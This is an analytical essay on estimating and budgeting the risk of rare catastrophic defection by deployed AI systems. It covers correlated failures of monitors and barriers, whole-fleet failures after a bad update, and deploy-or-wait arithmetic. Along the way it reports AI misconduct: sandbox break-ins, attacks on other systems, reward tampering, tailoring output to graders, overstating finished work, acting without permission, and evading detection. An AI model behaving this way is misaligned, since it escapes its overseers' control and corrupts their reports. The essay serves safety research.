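Suppose a developer's average estimate of p is one in a billion, but the true value could be much higher or lower. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe this uncertainty. It has a shape a and a rate b, and its mean is a/b. Roughly, it represents the knowledge someone would have after seeing a failures in b episodes, where a can be a fraction. Averaging the chance of survival over all the possible values of p gives

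P(no failure in N episodes) = (b / (b + N))^a

If a = 0.1 and b = 10^8, for example, the mean of p is one in a billion. Over ten billion episodes, the chance of no failure is (1/101)^0.1, or about 63%. If the developer knew that p was exactly one in a billion, the chance would be about 0.005%.

The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but in the uncertain case most of them come from the small chance that p is high. The median value of p is only about one in 170 billion, and there is a 17% chance that p is above its mean. A system with p above the mean would fail more than 50 times on average, so that 17% accounts for about 93% of the expected failures. If the first failure ends everything, later failures make no difference, so concentrating the same expected number of failures in fewer cases raises the chance of survival.

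Uncertainty about p, the chance of catastrophic defection in each episode, barely helps a developer with a strict risk budget. To keep the total risk to 1%, the developer could run about 10.1 million episodes if p were known and 10.6 million if it were uncertain. The difference becomes large only when the total risk is already high.

The 63% also depends on the shape of the distribution, and nobody has the data to determine which shape is right. All the rows below have the same mean.

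| a | b | Chance of no failure in ten billion episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^7 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 10^8 | 63% |
| 1 | 10^9 | 9% |
| p known exactly | | 0.005% |

After n clean episodes, Bayes' rule replaces b with b + n, so the estimated rate falls to a / (b + n). (Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a clean test record has the same form, with a = 1.) For a = 0.1 and b = 10^8, the estimates change as follows.

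| Clean episodes so far | Estimated p | Chance of no failure in the next ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 11 billion | 79% |
| 10 billion | 1 in 101 billion | 93% |
| 100 billion | 1 in a trillion | 99% |

The estimate falls because a dangerous system would probably have failed by now, so one with a long clean record is more likely to be safe.

A new model has its own failure rate p, and the old model's record is evidence about it only to the extent that the two models are alike. Suppose a developer runs 100 billion episodes. With one model throughout, the chance of no failure is about 50%. If the developer switches to a new model every ten billion episodes, and each model's rate is a fresh draw from the original distribution, the chance is 0.63^10, or about 1%. Assuming independent draws is too pessimistic, since successors usually have much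 in common with the models they replace. But frequent replacement still adds risk, which the successors' lower failure rates have to outweigh.

New uses also weaken the record, since it is evidence only about episodes like those already run.

### Barriers with a shared weakness

Suppose a defecting system has to get past three barriers, such as a monitor, an approval step and a network lock, and each fails once in a thousand attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion attempts. Weapon designers multiply the failure rates of separate safety subsystems in the same way.

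Now suppose that 1% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. Then

P(all three fail) ≈ 0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)^3 ≈ 10^-5

That is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the rate under independence. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. To bring that term down to one in a billion, the shared cause would have to account for only one in a million of each barrier's failures.

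No practical test could confirm such a small share, because each barrier would have to face about a billion attempts before the shared cause appeared once. Butler and Finelli made this point about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that at very low failure rates, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiments.

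### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

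Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs overlapped far more than that. A University of Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

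About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Ordinary testing may also remove faults unique to one program more easily than shared ones.

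Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small problem and had originally concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 models in five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 predicted. Among the 13 Pascal programs, this happened 419 times, compared with about 3 predicted.

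Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Agents from different companies, writing in different languages, made this mistake.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which is a useful improvement for ordinary software. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million, so assuming independence underestimated the failures by a factor of about 400. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, apparently because at least two of their three members had made the circle mistake.

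### Errors that language models have in common

A developer who uses one language model to monitor another needs the monitor to be right when the monitored model goes wrong. Measurements of ordinary errors suggest that the monitor is often wrong in the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not be better checks on each other. Models used as judges tended to overrate weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right if they had made the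 same mistake.

Models' errors show similar overlap in other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

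Taking many samples doesn't remove a shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. For a given question, repeated samples varied independently around their average, with correlations close to zero. But the models' averages were wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme values. A developer who looked only at the variation between samples would wrongly conclude that the errors were independent.

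Checking models in pairs can also be misleading. Suppose each of three barriers fails once in a thousand attempts, and each pair fails together once in a million, as it would if failures were independent. All three might still fail together once in a million, if the third fails every time the other two do. That is a thousand times the rate for independent failures, and testing two barriers at a time would not reveal it.

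Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a milder case of this in real models. All 67 models compared, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. The result rests on only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could account for some of them.

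These studies measured mistakes on exam questions and forecasts, not failures to notice an AI system's defection, so they don't supply a figure for the arithmetic above. They do suggest that 1% is an optimistic guess for three barriers that are all language models. A password that the agent doesn't have, or a person who must approve an action, shares fewer weaknesses with a model than another model would, but a person shares more of them when relying on the model's own summary of what it is about to do.

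### One change that reaches every copy

Copies can also fail together because someone changes all of them at once, as happened before Grok began to praise Hitler on X in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on 7 July accidentally restored outdated instructions. The instructions included matching the tone of the posts Grok was answering and replying like a human. xAI blamed them, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

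The update was live for 16 hours, which at an illustrative billion episodes a day would be about 670 million episodes. Tests of the model with its earlier instructions would not have predicted its behaviour in any of them, so a developer estimating p has to include the chance of a bad update as well as the chance of failure in normal operation.

Whether simultaneous defections are worse than separate ones depends on how many it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 agents each run an important service, such as a hospital's records or a region's electricity, and each defects on one day in 1,000. The expected number of defections is one a day, whether they happen together or separately.

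| | Chance per day if agents defect separately | Chance per day if they all defect together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one defects | 63% | 0.1% |
| At least ten defect | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

If one defection is enough to cause an unrecoverable loss, the agents are safer when they fail together, because defections then happen on far fewer days. But if people can cope with nine failures at a time and not ten, independent defections would cause a catastrophe about once every 25,000 years, while simultaneous defections would cause one about every three years.

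The second case is more realistic for most current systems, because recovery usually depends on something else still working. A hospital that loses its records can send patients to another hospital, unless that hospital has lost its records too. Repair crews can deal with a few failures a day and learn from the earliest ones, but when a thousand arrive together, there are no earlier ones to learn from. Requiring two copies to approve an action also doesn't help if both defect at the same time. If each copy wrongly approves one action in 1,000, two independent copies will both do so once in a million, but two copies that fail on the same occasions will do so once in 1,000.

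The per-episode rate does not account for this kind of catastrophe. Each of the thousand episodes might do only limited, repairable harm on its own, so none would count as a catastrophic defection.

Copies of a model can act together without communicating. If a model misbehaves only after a certain date, or when it reads about a certain event, every copy that meets the trigger will respond in much the same way. A model that defects only when it expects to succeed could also reach the same conclusion in many places at once.

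Failures that affect every copy are at least easy to notice. xAI noticed the problem with Grok the next morning, and one correction fixed the whole service, whereas a single misbehaving agent can go unnoticed for months. Developers can take advantage of this by releasing each update to a small share of users first. This catches faults that appear quickly, as Grok's did, but a fault triggered by a later date would go undetected in the trial and reach everyone.

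### Risk over the length of an episode

So far p has been the same for every episode, whether it lasts a minute or a day. A longer episode gives a model more chances to go wrong, but the risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the episode's length.

The nearest data concern failure at ordinary tasks. METR gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people needed for the same work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

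P(success) = (1/2)^(t / h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that the agents rarely recovered from an early mistake.

The formula predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured ratio was about a quarter (15 minutes to 59 minutes), which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But across the models METR tested, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% length at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% length, so the agents did worse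 on short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of k makes a large difference at high reliability. If an agent succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies that it succeeds at 99% of nine-minute tasks. With k = 0.6, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a task length for 99% success that is about 20 times longer. Ord therefore regards such figures as deeply uncertain.

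A hazard that falls across a set of tasks may not fall within any single task. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 1 per hour and half have a hazard of 0.1. Among five-hour tasks, nearly all the agent's successes are on the easier kind, so the hazard for the whole set appears to fall from 0.55 to 0.11 per hour even though it is constant in each task. The estimated p of a system with a clean record falls for the same reason. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's type of curve can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

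Zhao avoided the problem by looking at repeated runs. If the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task of similar difficulty. If the hazard falls as the agent works, the single long run should succeed more often, because its second half is safer than its first. If the hazard rises, the two short runs should both succeed more often than the long one.

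In METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older of two data sets, the short runs did better, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer data, Zhao could test five leading models in the same way, and three gave this result. None of ten did when Zhao used only tasks for which people's times had been measured instead of estimated. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder, minute for minute, than short ones. If long tasks are harder, a constant hazard would look like a rising one.

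All of this concerns failing at a task, which is different from defecting. An agent can fail by misreading a file, and it can defect while doing the task perfectly. Nobody has estimated k for defection, although its value affects how developers should use agents. The table compares one ten-hour episode with ten separate one-hour episodes, assuming the total risk is small.

| k | Risk of one ten-hour episode, compared with ten one-hour episodes |
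|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 times as high |
| 1 | The same |
| 2 | 10 times as high |

Restarting agents often would make them safer if the hazard of defection rises during an episode, and more dangerous if it falls. The persona drift measured in long coding sessions appeared early and then declined slightly, which is weak evidence that the hazard falls, though this was drift in tone, not defection. The break-ins of 2026 happened in runs of 10 to 34 hours, much longer than most of Anthropic's tests, which is weak evidence that the hazard rises.

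Episode length affects the risk budget whatever the value of k. If the hazard per hour stays constant and the average task becomes twice as long, p doubles even if the model stays the same. A developer whose agents are taking on longer tasks would therefore do better to limit risk per hour of operation than per episode.

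## Judging whether rare defection buys time for better systems

A developer might accept a small risk from today's AI system because the system helps people build a safer successor. This reasoning works only if waiting is dangerous too. If nothing else threatened people in the meantime, the safest plan would be to build the successor without the current system's help, however long that took.

### The deploy-or-wait inequality

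Let b be the yearly hazard of an unrecoverable loss that people face anyway, for example from other developers' systems, misuse of AI or nuclear war. Let L be the yearly hazard that deployment adds. A safe successor arrives after D years if the present system helps to build it, and after W years if it doesn't. The chance of reaching the successor is exp(−(b + L)D) with deployment and exp(−bW) without it. Deployment gives the better chance only if (b + L)D is less than bW, which means that

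L < b(W/D − 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 2%, W is six years and D is four. Then L must be below 1% a year. At a trillion episodes a year, the per-episode rate must be below one in 10^14.

| Hazard added by deployment (L) | Rate per episode | Chance of reaching the successor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1 in 10^15 | 91.9% |
| 1% | 1 in 10^14 | 88.7% |
| 2% | 2 in 10^14 | 85.2% |
| 10% | 1 in 10^13 | 61.9% |
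| None, because the developer waits | | 88.7% |

A system ten times safer than the limit improves the odds by about 3 percentage points, while one ten times more dangerous worsens them by about 27. The gain is small because even a perfectly safe system would spare people only two years of risk at 2% a year. So a developer who could be wrong about L by a factor of ten in either direction has much more to lose than to gain.

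The limit also depends heavily on the schedule. If the successor takes five years instead of four, L has to stay below 0.4%, and if it takes six, deployment has no advantage. The United States made a similar bet on the schedule when it kept substandard nuclear weapons in service because it expected to replace them.

A limit of 1% a year is 10,000 times looser than the one-in-a-million budget used earlier as an example limit on unrecoverable loss. The inequality only compares two options, and both may be terrible. It also allows more risk as b rises, so a developer who believes the world is already very dangerous can use it to justify a very dangerous system. No test can confirm a rate of one in 10^14, and b, W and D are guesses too.

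### How rivals change the answer

So far b has been the same whether or not the developer deploys. But a successful release shows rivals what is possible and attracts money to the field, which may lead others to build dangerous systems sooner. If deployment changes the background hazard from b to b′, the condition becomes

L < bW/D − b′

With the same numbers, L must be below 3% − b′. If deployment raises the background hazard from 2% to 2.5%, the limit on L falls from 1% to 0.5%. At 3% the limit is zero, and at 4% even a system that never defects would lower the chance of reaching the successor from 88.7% to 85.2%. Deployment could also reduce the background hazard, for example by helping people fix flaws in important software. If b′ is 1%, the limit on L is 2%.

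AI companies often argue that holding back would be more dangerous, because a less careful company would take their place. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). The fear has some basis. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

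However, every developer can make this argument at the same time. Suppose five developers each run a system that adds 0.4% a year to the hazard, and all other dangers add another 0.4%. Each developer faces a background hazard of 2% a year, and if W is six years and D is four, each correctly concludes that deploying is better than waiting alone. With all five deploying, the total risk over four years is 9.2%. If all five waited, the hazard would be 0.4% a year, and they could spend 24 years building the successor before the total risk reached 9.2%.

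Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed in its own decisions, from pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate in ways that others can verify. Anthropic says it wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for pacing across the field as soon as possible. The distinction applies to this example because no developer can get the benefit of the 24 years by acting alone.

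### Risk across a series of systems

The successor will probably not be perfectly safe, so developers face the same choice again with each generation. If exposure grows by a factor g from one generation to the next and p falls by a factor s, the expected number of catastrophes per generation changes by a factor of g/s. When g/s is below 1, the total over all generations, however many there are, is at most

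(expected number in the first generation) / (1 − g/s)

When g/s is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table shows the total risk up to and including each generation, assuming that exposure grows tenfold per generation and that the first generation carries a 0.1% risk.

| Generation | p falls threefold each time | p falls tenfold | p falls thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
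| 2 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 6 | 44% | 0.6% | 0.15% |

A developer in the first column could truthfully say that every model was three times safer per episode than the last, even though each generation carried more than three times the total risk of the one before. After two generations, the columns are still hard to tell apart.

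EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, estimated from test scores in five Anthropic system cards that known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months, or fall eightfold each year. That would outpace a yearly doubling of use, but not a yearly tenfold increase. However, the scores aren't rates of misbehaviour, and they cover only kinds that developers already know to look for. A more capable model is also more likely to succeed when it attempts harm, so the rate of attempts per episode has to fall faster than use grows to keep the total risk constant.

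### Learning from small failures

The most hopeful view is that early systems fail in ways people can survive, notice and fix. Each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so people can use a model they already trust to help check the next one. This can work even if safety measures are imperfect. Well-behaved systems can patch software, test new models and watch for intruders if they greatly outnumber badly behaved ones. A clear demonstration of danger might also persuade governments to act before a catastrophe.

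Anthropic's response to the 2026 break-ins gives this view some support. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built an automatic filter that blocks a model's action and ends the run if the model seems to be breaking out of its test environment. It also paused riskier training exercises for several weeks. Outside testers must now check that each exercise can be solved before they run it, because models given an impossible task tend to look for ways around the rules.

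To test a theory about the cause, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's ordinary models did not go as far in the same simulations, so removing such exercises from training probably prevents some dangerous behaviour.

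Anthropic had already caught some of these problems during training. In February 2026, Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign that it was tailoring its output to win a grader's approval. Anthropic went back to a version from before the habit appeared, losing three days of training. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises.

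But the same account shows that repairs can fall behind. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing exercises faster than its systems could check them, and reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. The company suspects that these gaps contributed to the break-ins. This method also can't prevent the first failure that people don't survive.

### How much AI can speed up safety research

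The time that deployment saves, W − D, depends on how much of the remaining safety work AI can do. Suppose people would need six years to do the work, and AI does a share of it ten times as fast. With b at 2%, the limit on L changes with that share as follows.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Years to the successor | Limit on L |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | 0.2% a year |
| 37% | 4.0 | 1% |
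| 50% | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 8.5% |

The present speed-up is probably modest. EleutherAI estimates that AI makes the people who develop AI about 20% faster. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% boost, but METR had found that developers overstate how much AI helps them, so EleutherAI reduced the figure by an amount it admits is a guess. If safety research sped up equally, a 20% boost would cut six years of work to five, and the limit on L would be 0.4% a year. A 50% boost would cut the work to four years, and the limit would be 1% a year.

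Speed helps only if the research is good, and people may be unable to tell whether it is. Josh Clymer's essay *Training AI to do alignment research* summarises a worry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth have raised about automating safety research: people want AI to do this work because they don't know how to do it themselves, so they could end up training it to repeat their mistakes or to produce research that only looks right.

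Current models already make weak work look good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell what they have done, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. They mostly do this on hard tasks that a program can't easily check, and much of the remaining safety research probably consists of such tasks.

Clymer suggests that even when people can't judge a research result, they may be able to judge whether a model gathers evidence and changes its mind sensibly. Developers could train models on questions where graders have no strong opinions, then rely on the same habits for harder questions. They could test this by withholding everything published after 2020 from the models and seeing whether the models make the discoveries that people made later.

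Clymer's plan requires that the models not be seriously misaligned at the start, and that they not become so as their research grows too complex for people to follow. He hopes that models could monitor each other and correct any drift. A critic in the comments doubts that a group of models with slightly wrong goals would correct itself. Language models also share some errors, which is a reason not to rely on them to catch each other's mistakes.

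Much of this disagreement concerns handing research over to AI completely. One commenter points out that AI can speed up research without anyone deferring to it. On that view, models that complete week-long programming tasks but have no interesting ideas could make safety work five to ten times as fast. Another replies that this would require more than 90% of the work to consist of such tasks, and that the bottleneck is understanding. The two would disagree about which row of the table above applies. A developer can already test whether AI speeds up safety research without a complete handover, by measuring whether projects that use AI finish sooner and reach correct results.

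### Problems that appear only in stronger models

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes three ways that training could produce a dangerous model. In early 2024 he estimated the probability that each would become a catastrophic problem.

| Source of the problem | Hubinger's estimate |
|---|---|
| Larger amounts of pretraining alone | 5–10% |
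| Training with rewards that accidentally selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% |
| Training with rewards on long tasks that involve influencing the world | 20–25% |

Early models provide the least evidence about the source with the largest estimate, because developers have only recently begun to train models on very long tasks. A decade of fixing chatbots might do nothing to solve this problem. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Jan Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman. Hubinger agrees that the hardest part will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

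If they are right, the successor may look safe without being safe, but the inequality assumes that it is safe whenever it arrives. Deploying a system with L at 0.1% raises the chance of reaching the successor from 88.7% to 91.9%. That advantage disappears if a successor built slowly has a 10% chance of being secretly dangerous and one built quickly has more than a 13% chance. Two extra years of checking could easily lower the risk by those three percentage points.

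### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise the stranger objection that safety measures can increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would then fall from a greater height.

Applied to AI, the argument has three main premises. A serious failure, meaning one that kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be. And safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. On this argument, a system that defects very rarely makes the eventual failure worse, because people trust it with more and build stronger systems before anything goes wrong.

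Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that safety can improve faster than danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people to write rules and operate controls. Each further step towards perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes pull ahead for a while, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

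They present the argument as a puzzle and ask readers which premise to reject. The weakest premise is that failure is certain, which is true only if the risks summed across generations grow without limit. In the earlier table, failure becomes nearly certain in the long run if p falls threefold per generation, but the total risk never exceeds about 0.15% if p falls thirtyfold. Their doubts about near-perfect safety give reason to expect the slower decline but don't prove it.

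The argument also assumes that people will keep building stronger systems. If they can stop, they don't have to choose between making failures rarer and having one early, while systems are weaker. The argument is also weaker against measures such as backups, which limit the damage from a failure however capable the system is. But it is right that rare failure has a real drawback, since a developer whose system almost never misbehaves gets fewer small warnings before a large failure.

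### What EleutherAI's model depends on

If AI systems help build their successors, one generation's faults can pass to the next. EleutherAI built a mathematical model of this process. The model divides the work that AI systems do on their successors into two kinds. Cooperative work tends to produce systems that people can oversee, and uncooperative work tends to produce systems that resist oversight.

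Leaving out human labour, a simplified version of one step is

new uncooperative share = (1 − f) × (k(1 − q) + rq)

Here q is the current uncooperative share, and the leakage rate k is the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems. The parameter r measures how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, and f is the fraction of misbehaviour that people have detected and fixed.

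EleutherAI's central estimates are 5% for q, 6.2% for k, 1 for r and 28% for f. Without human labour, the next uncooperative share would be 0.72 × (5.9% + 5%), or about 8%. If the step is repeated with the same rates, the share levels off at about 14%. People still do most of the work of building AI, which keeps the share near 5% for now. In the full model, it eventually settles at about 25%, partly because uncooperative systems find ways to evade detection, which lowers f.

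EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes would keep the share below 10%.

| Factor | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative work | Less than 0.7 times that of cooperative work |
| Effort spent on monitoring | About three times as much |
| Speed of fixing known problems | About six times as fast |

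Fixing problems faster has limited value on its own. Even extremely fast fixing only reduces the share to about 8%, because people can't fix problems they haven't detected.

The initial share makes no difference to the long-run result. A developer who makes one generation unusually safe but leaves the other rates unchanged only delays the problem. Under this model, deploying a system to buy time is worthwhile only if people use that time to make lasting improvements in detecting, fixing or preventing misbehaviour.

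EleutherAI also tested how much warning people would get. It ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and 35% of the runs ended well. If observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI came to contribute as much as people do to building new AI, 60% of runs ended well, compared with 29% if it was higher. However, for every good run there was a bad run whose observed misbehaviour never differed from the good run's by more than two percentage points. Rising misbehaviour is therefore a useful warning sign, but EleutherAI concludes that a clean record never guarantees safety.

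The model's inputs are rough. EleutherAI doesn't know whether monitors catch 30% or 90% of misbehaviour, and it assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. The leakage rate is also constant, so the model can't represent a research breakthrough or the sudden new problems that Hubinger expects unless someone adds them by hand. When EleutherAI raised leakage to 90% to imitate *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI takeover, developers needed about thirty times as much effective monitoring and fixing to keep the uncooperative share just above 10%. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting what will happen, and it doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

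### Decisions to hold back in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had usually been more cautious in public but said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that at the start of September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

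Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dropped its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October release. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. So p doesn't necessarily fall with each generation, even over a few months.

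OpenAI showed that a large company can give up a nearly finished product for safety reasons. But it kept building stronger models, and said it would work on the safety of future ones, which it expected to be even more capable. In the inequality's terms, it avoided the L of one release without slowing the arrival of the next system.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined a call in September for a slower pace across the industry, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Altman later praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on development. These statements suggest that the companies recognise the problem in the five-developer example, though they don't bind anyone.

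By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest future models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, who said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some wanted to reserve such models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

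Companies already commonly keep models internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which its staff used heavily for programming, agent work and generating data. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, since it involved unreleased models.

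### Full release, limited use and waiting

Internal use is an option between full release and waiting. It greatly reduces the number of episodes, but each one may be more dangerous because a company's own agents can often access its code, its training systems and the successor. The table compares the options using invented figures, including a per-episode rate that is a hundred times higher for internal use.

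| | Full release | Limited use | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes a year | 1 trillion | 1 billion | None |
| Rate per episode (p) | 2 in 10^14 | 2 in 10^12 | |
| Hazard added (L) | 2% a year | 0.2% | None |
| Background hazard | 2.5% a year | 2% | 2% |
| Years to the successor | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Chance of reaching it | 83.5% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

Limited use is the best option here because safety research needs far fewer episodes than the public does. Most of the trillion episodes in a full release would not help produce the successor sooner. But waiting would be better if p under limited use were more than about 3.3 times the figure in the table. A company could also lose the advantage of limited use if it used its internal model mainly to build stronger models faster, leaving less time to make the successor safe.

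Full release has benefits that the table leaves out. Users get help with their work, and their varied requests reveal failures that a company's own staff would not find. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice problems or object to them. A company could keep some of these benefits by releasing a weaker model widely and giving independent testers access to the stronger one.

Waiting is a better option if people use the time to learn how dangerous the system is. Suppose L is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% a year, with b, W and D as in the first example. Deploying at once gives an average chance of 83.8% of reaching the successor, and waiting gives 88.7%. If the developer instead studies the system for a year and finds out which value is right, it can deploy the system if L is 0.1% and hold it back if L is 5%. The average chance then rises to 89.4%, even if the study delays a deployed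 system's help by the full year. Real studies can't measure L this precisely, but they can sometimes show that it is high before deployment has exposed anyone to the risk.
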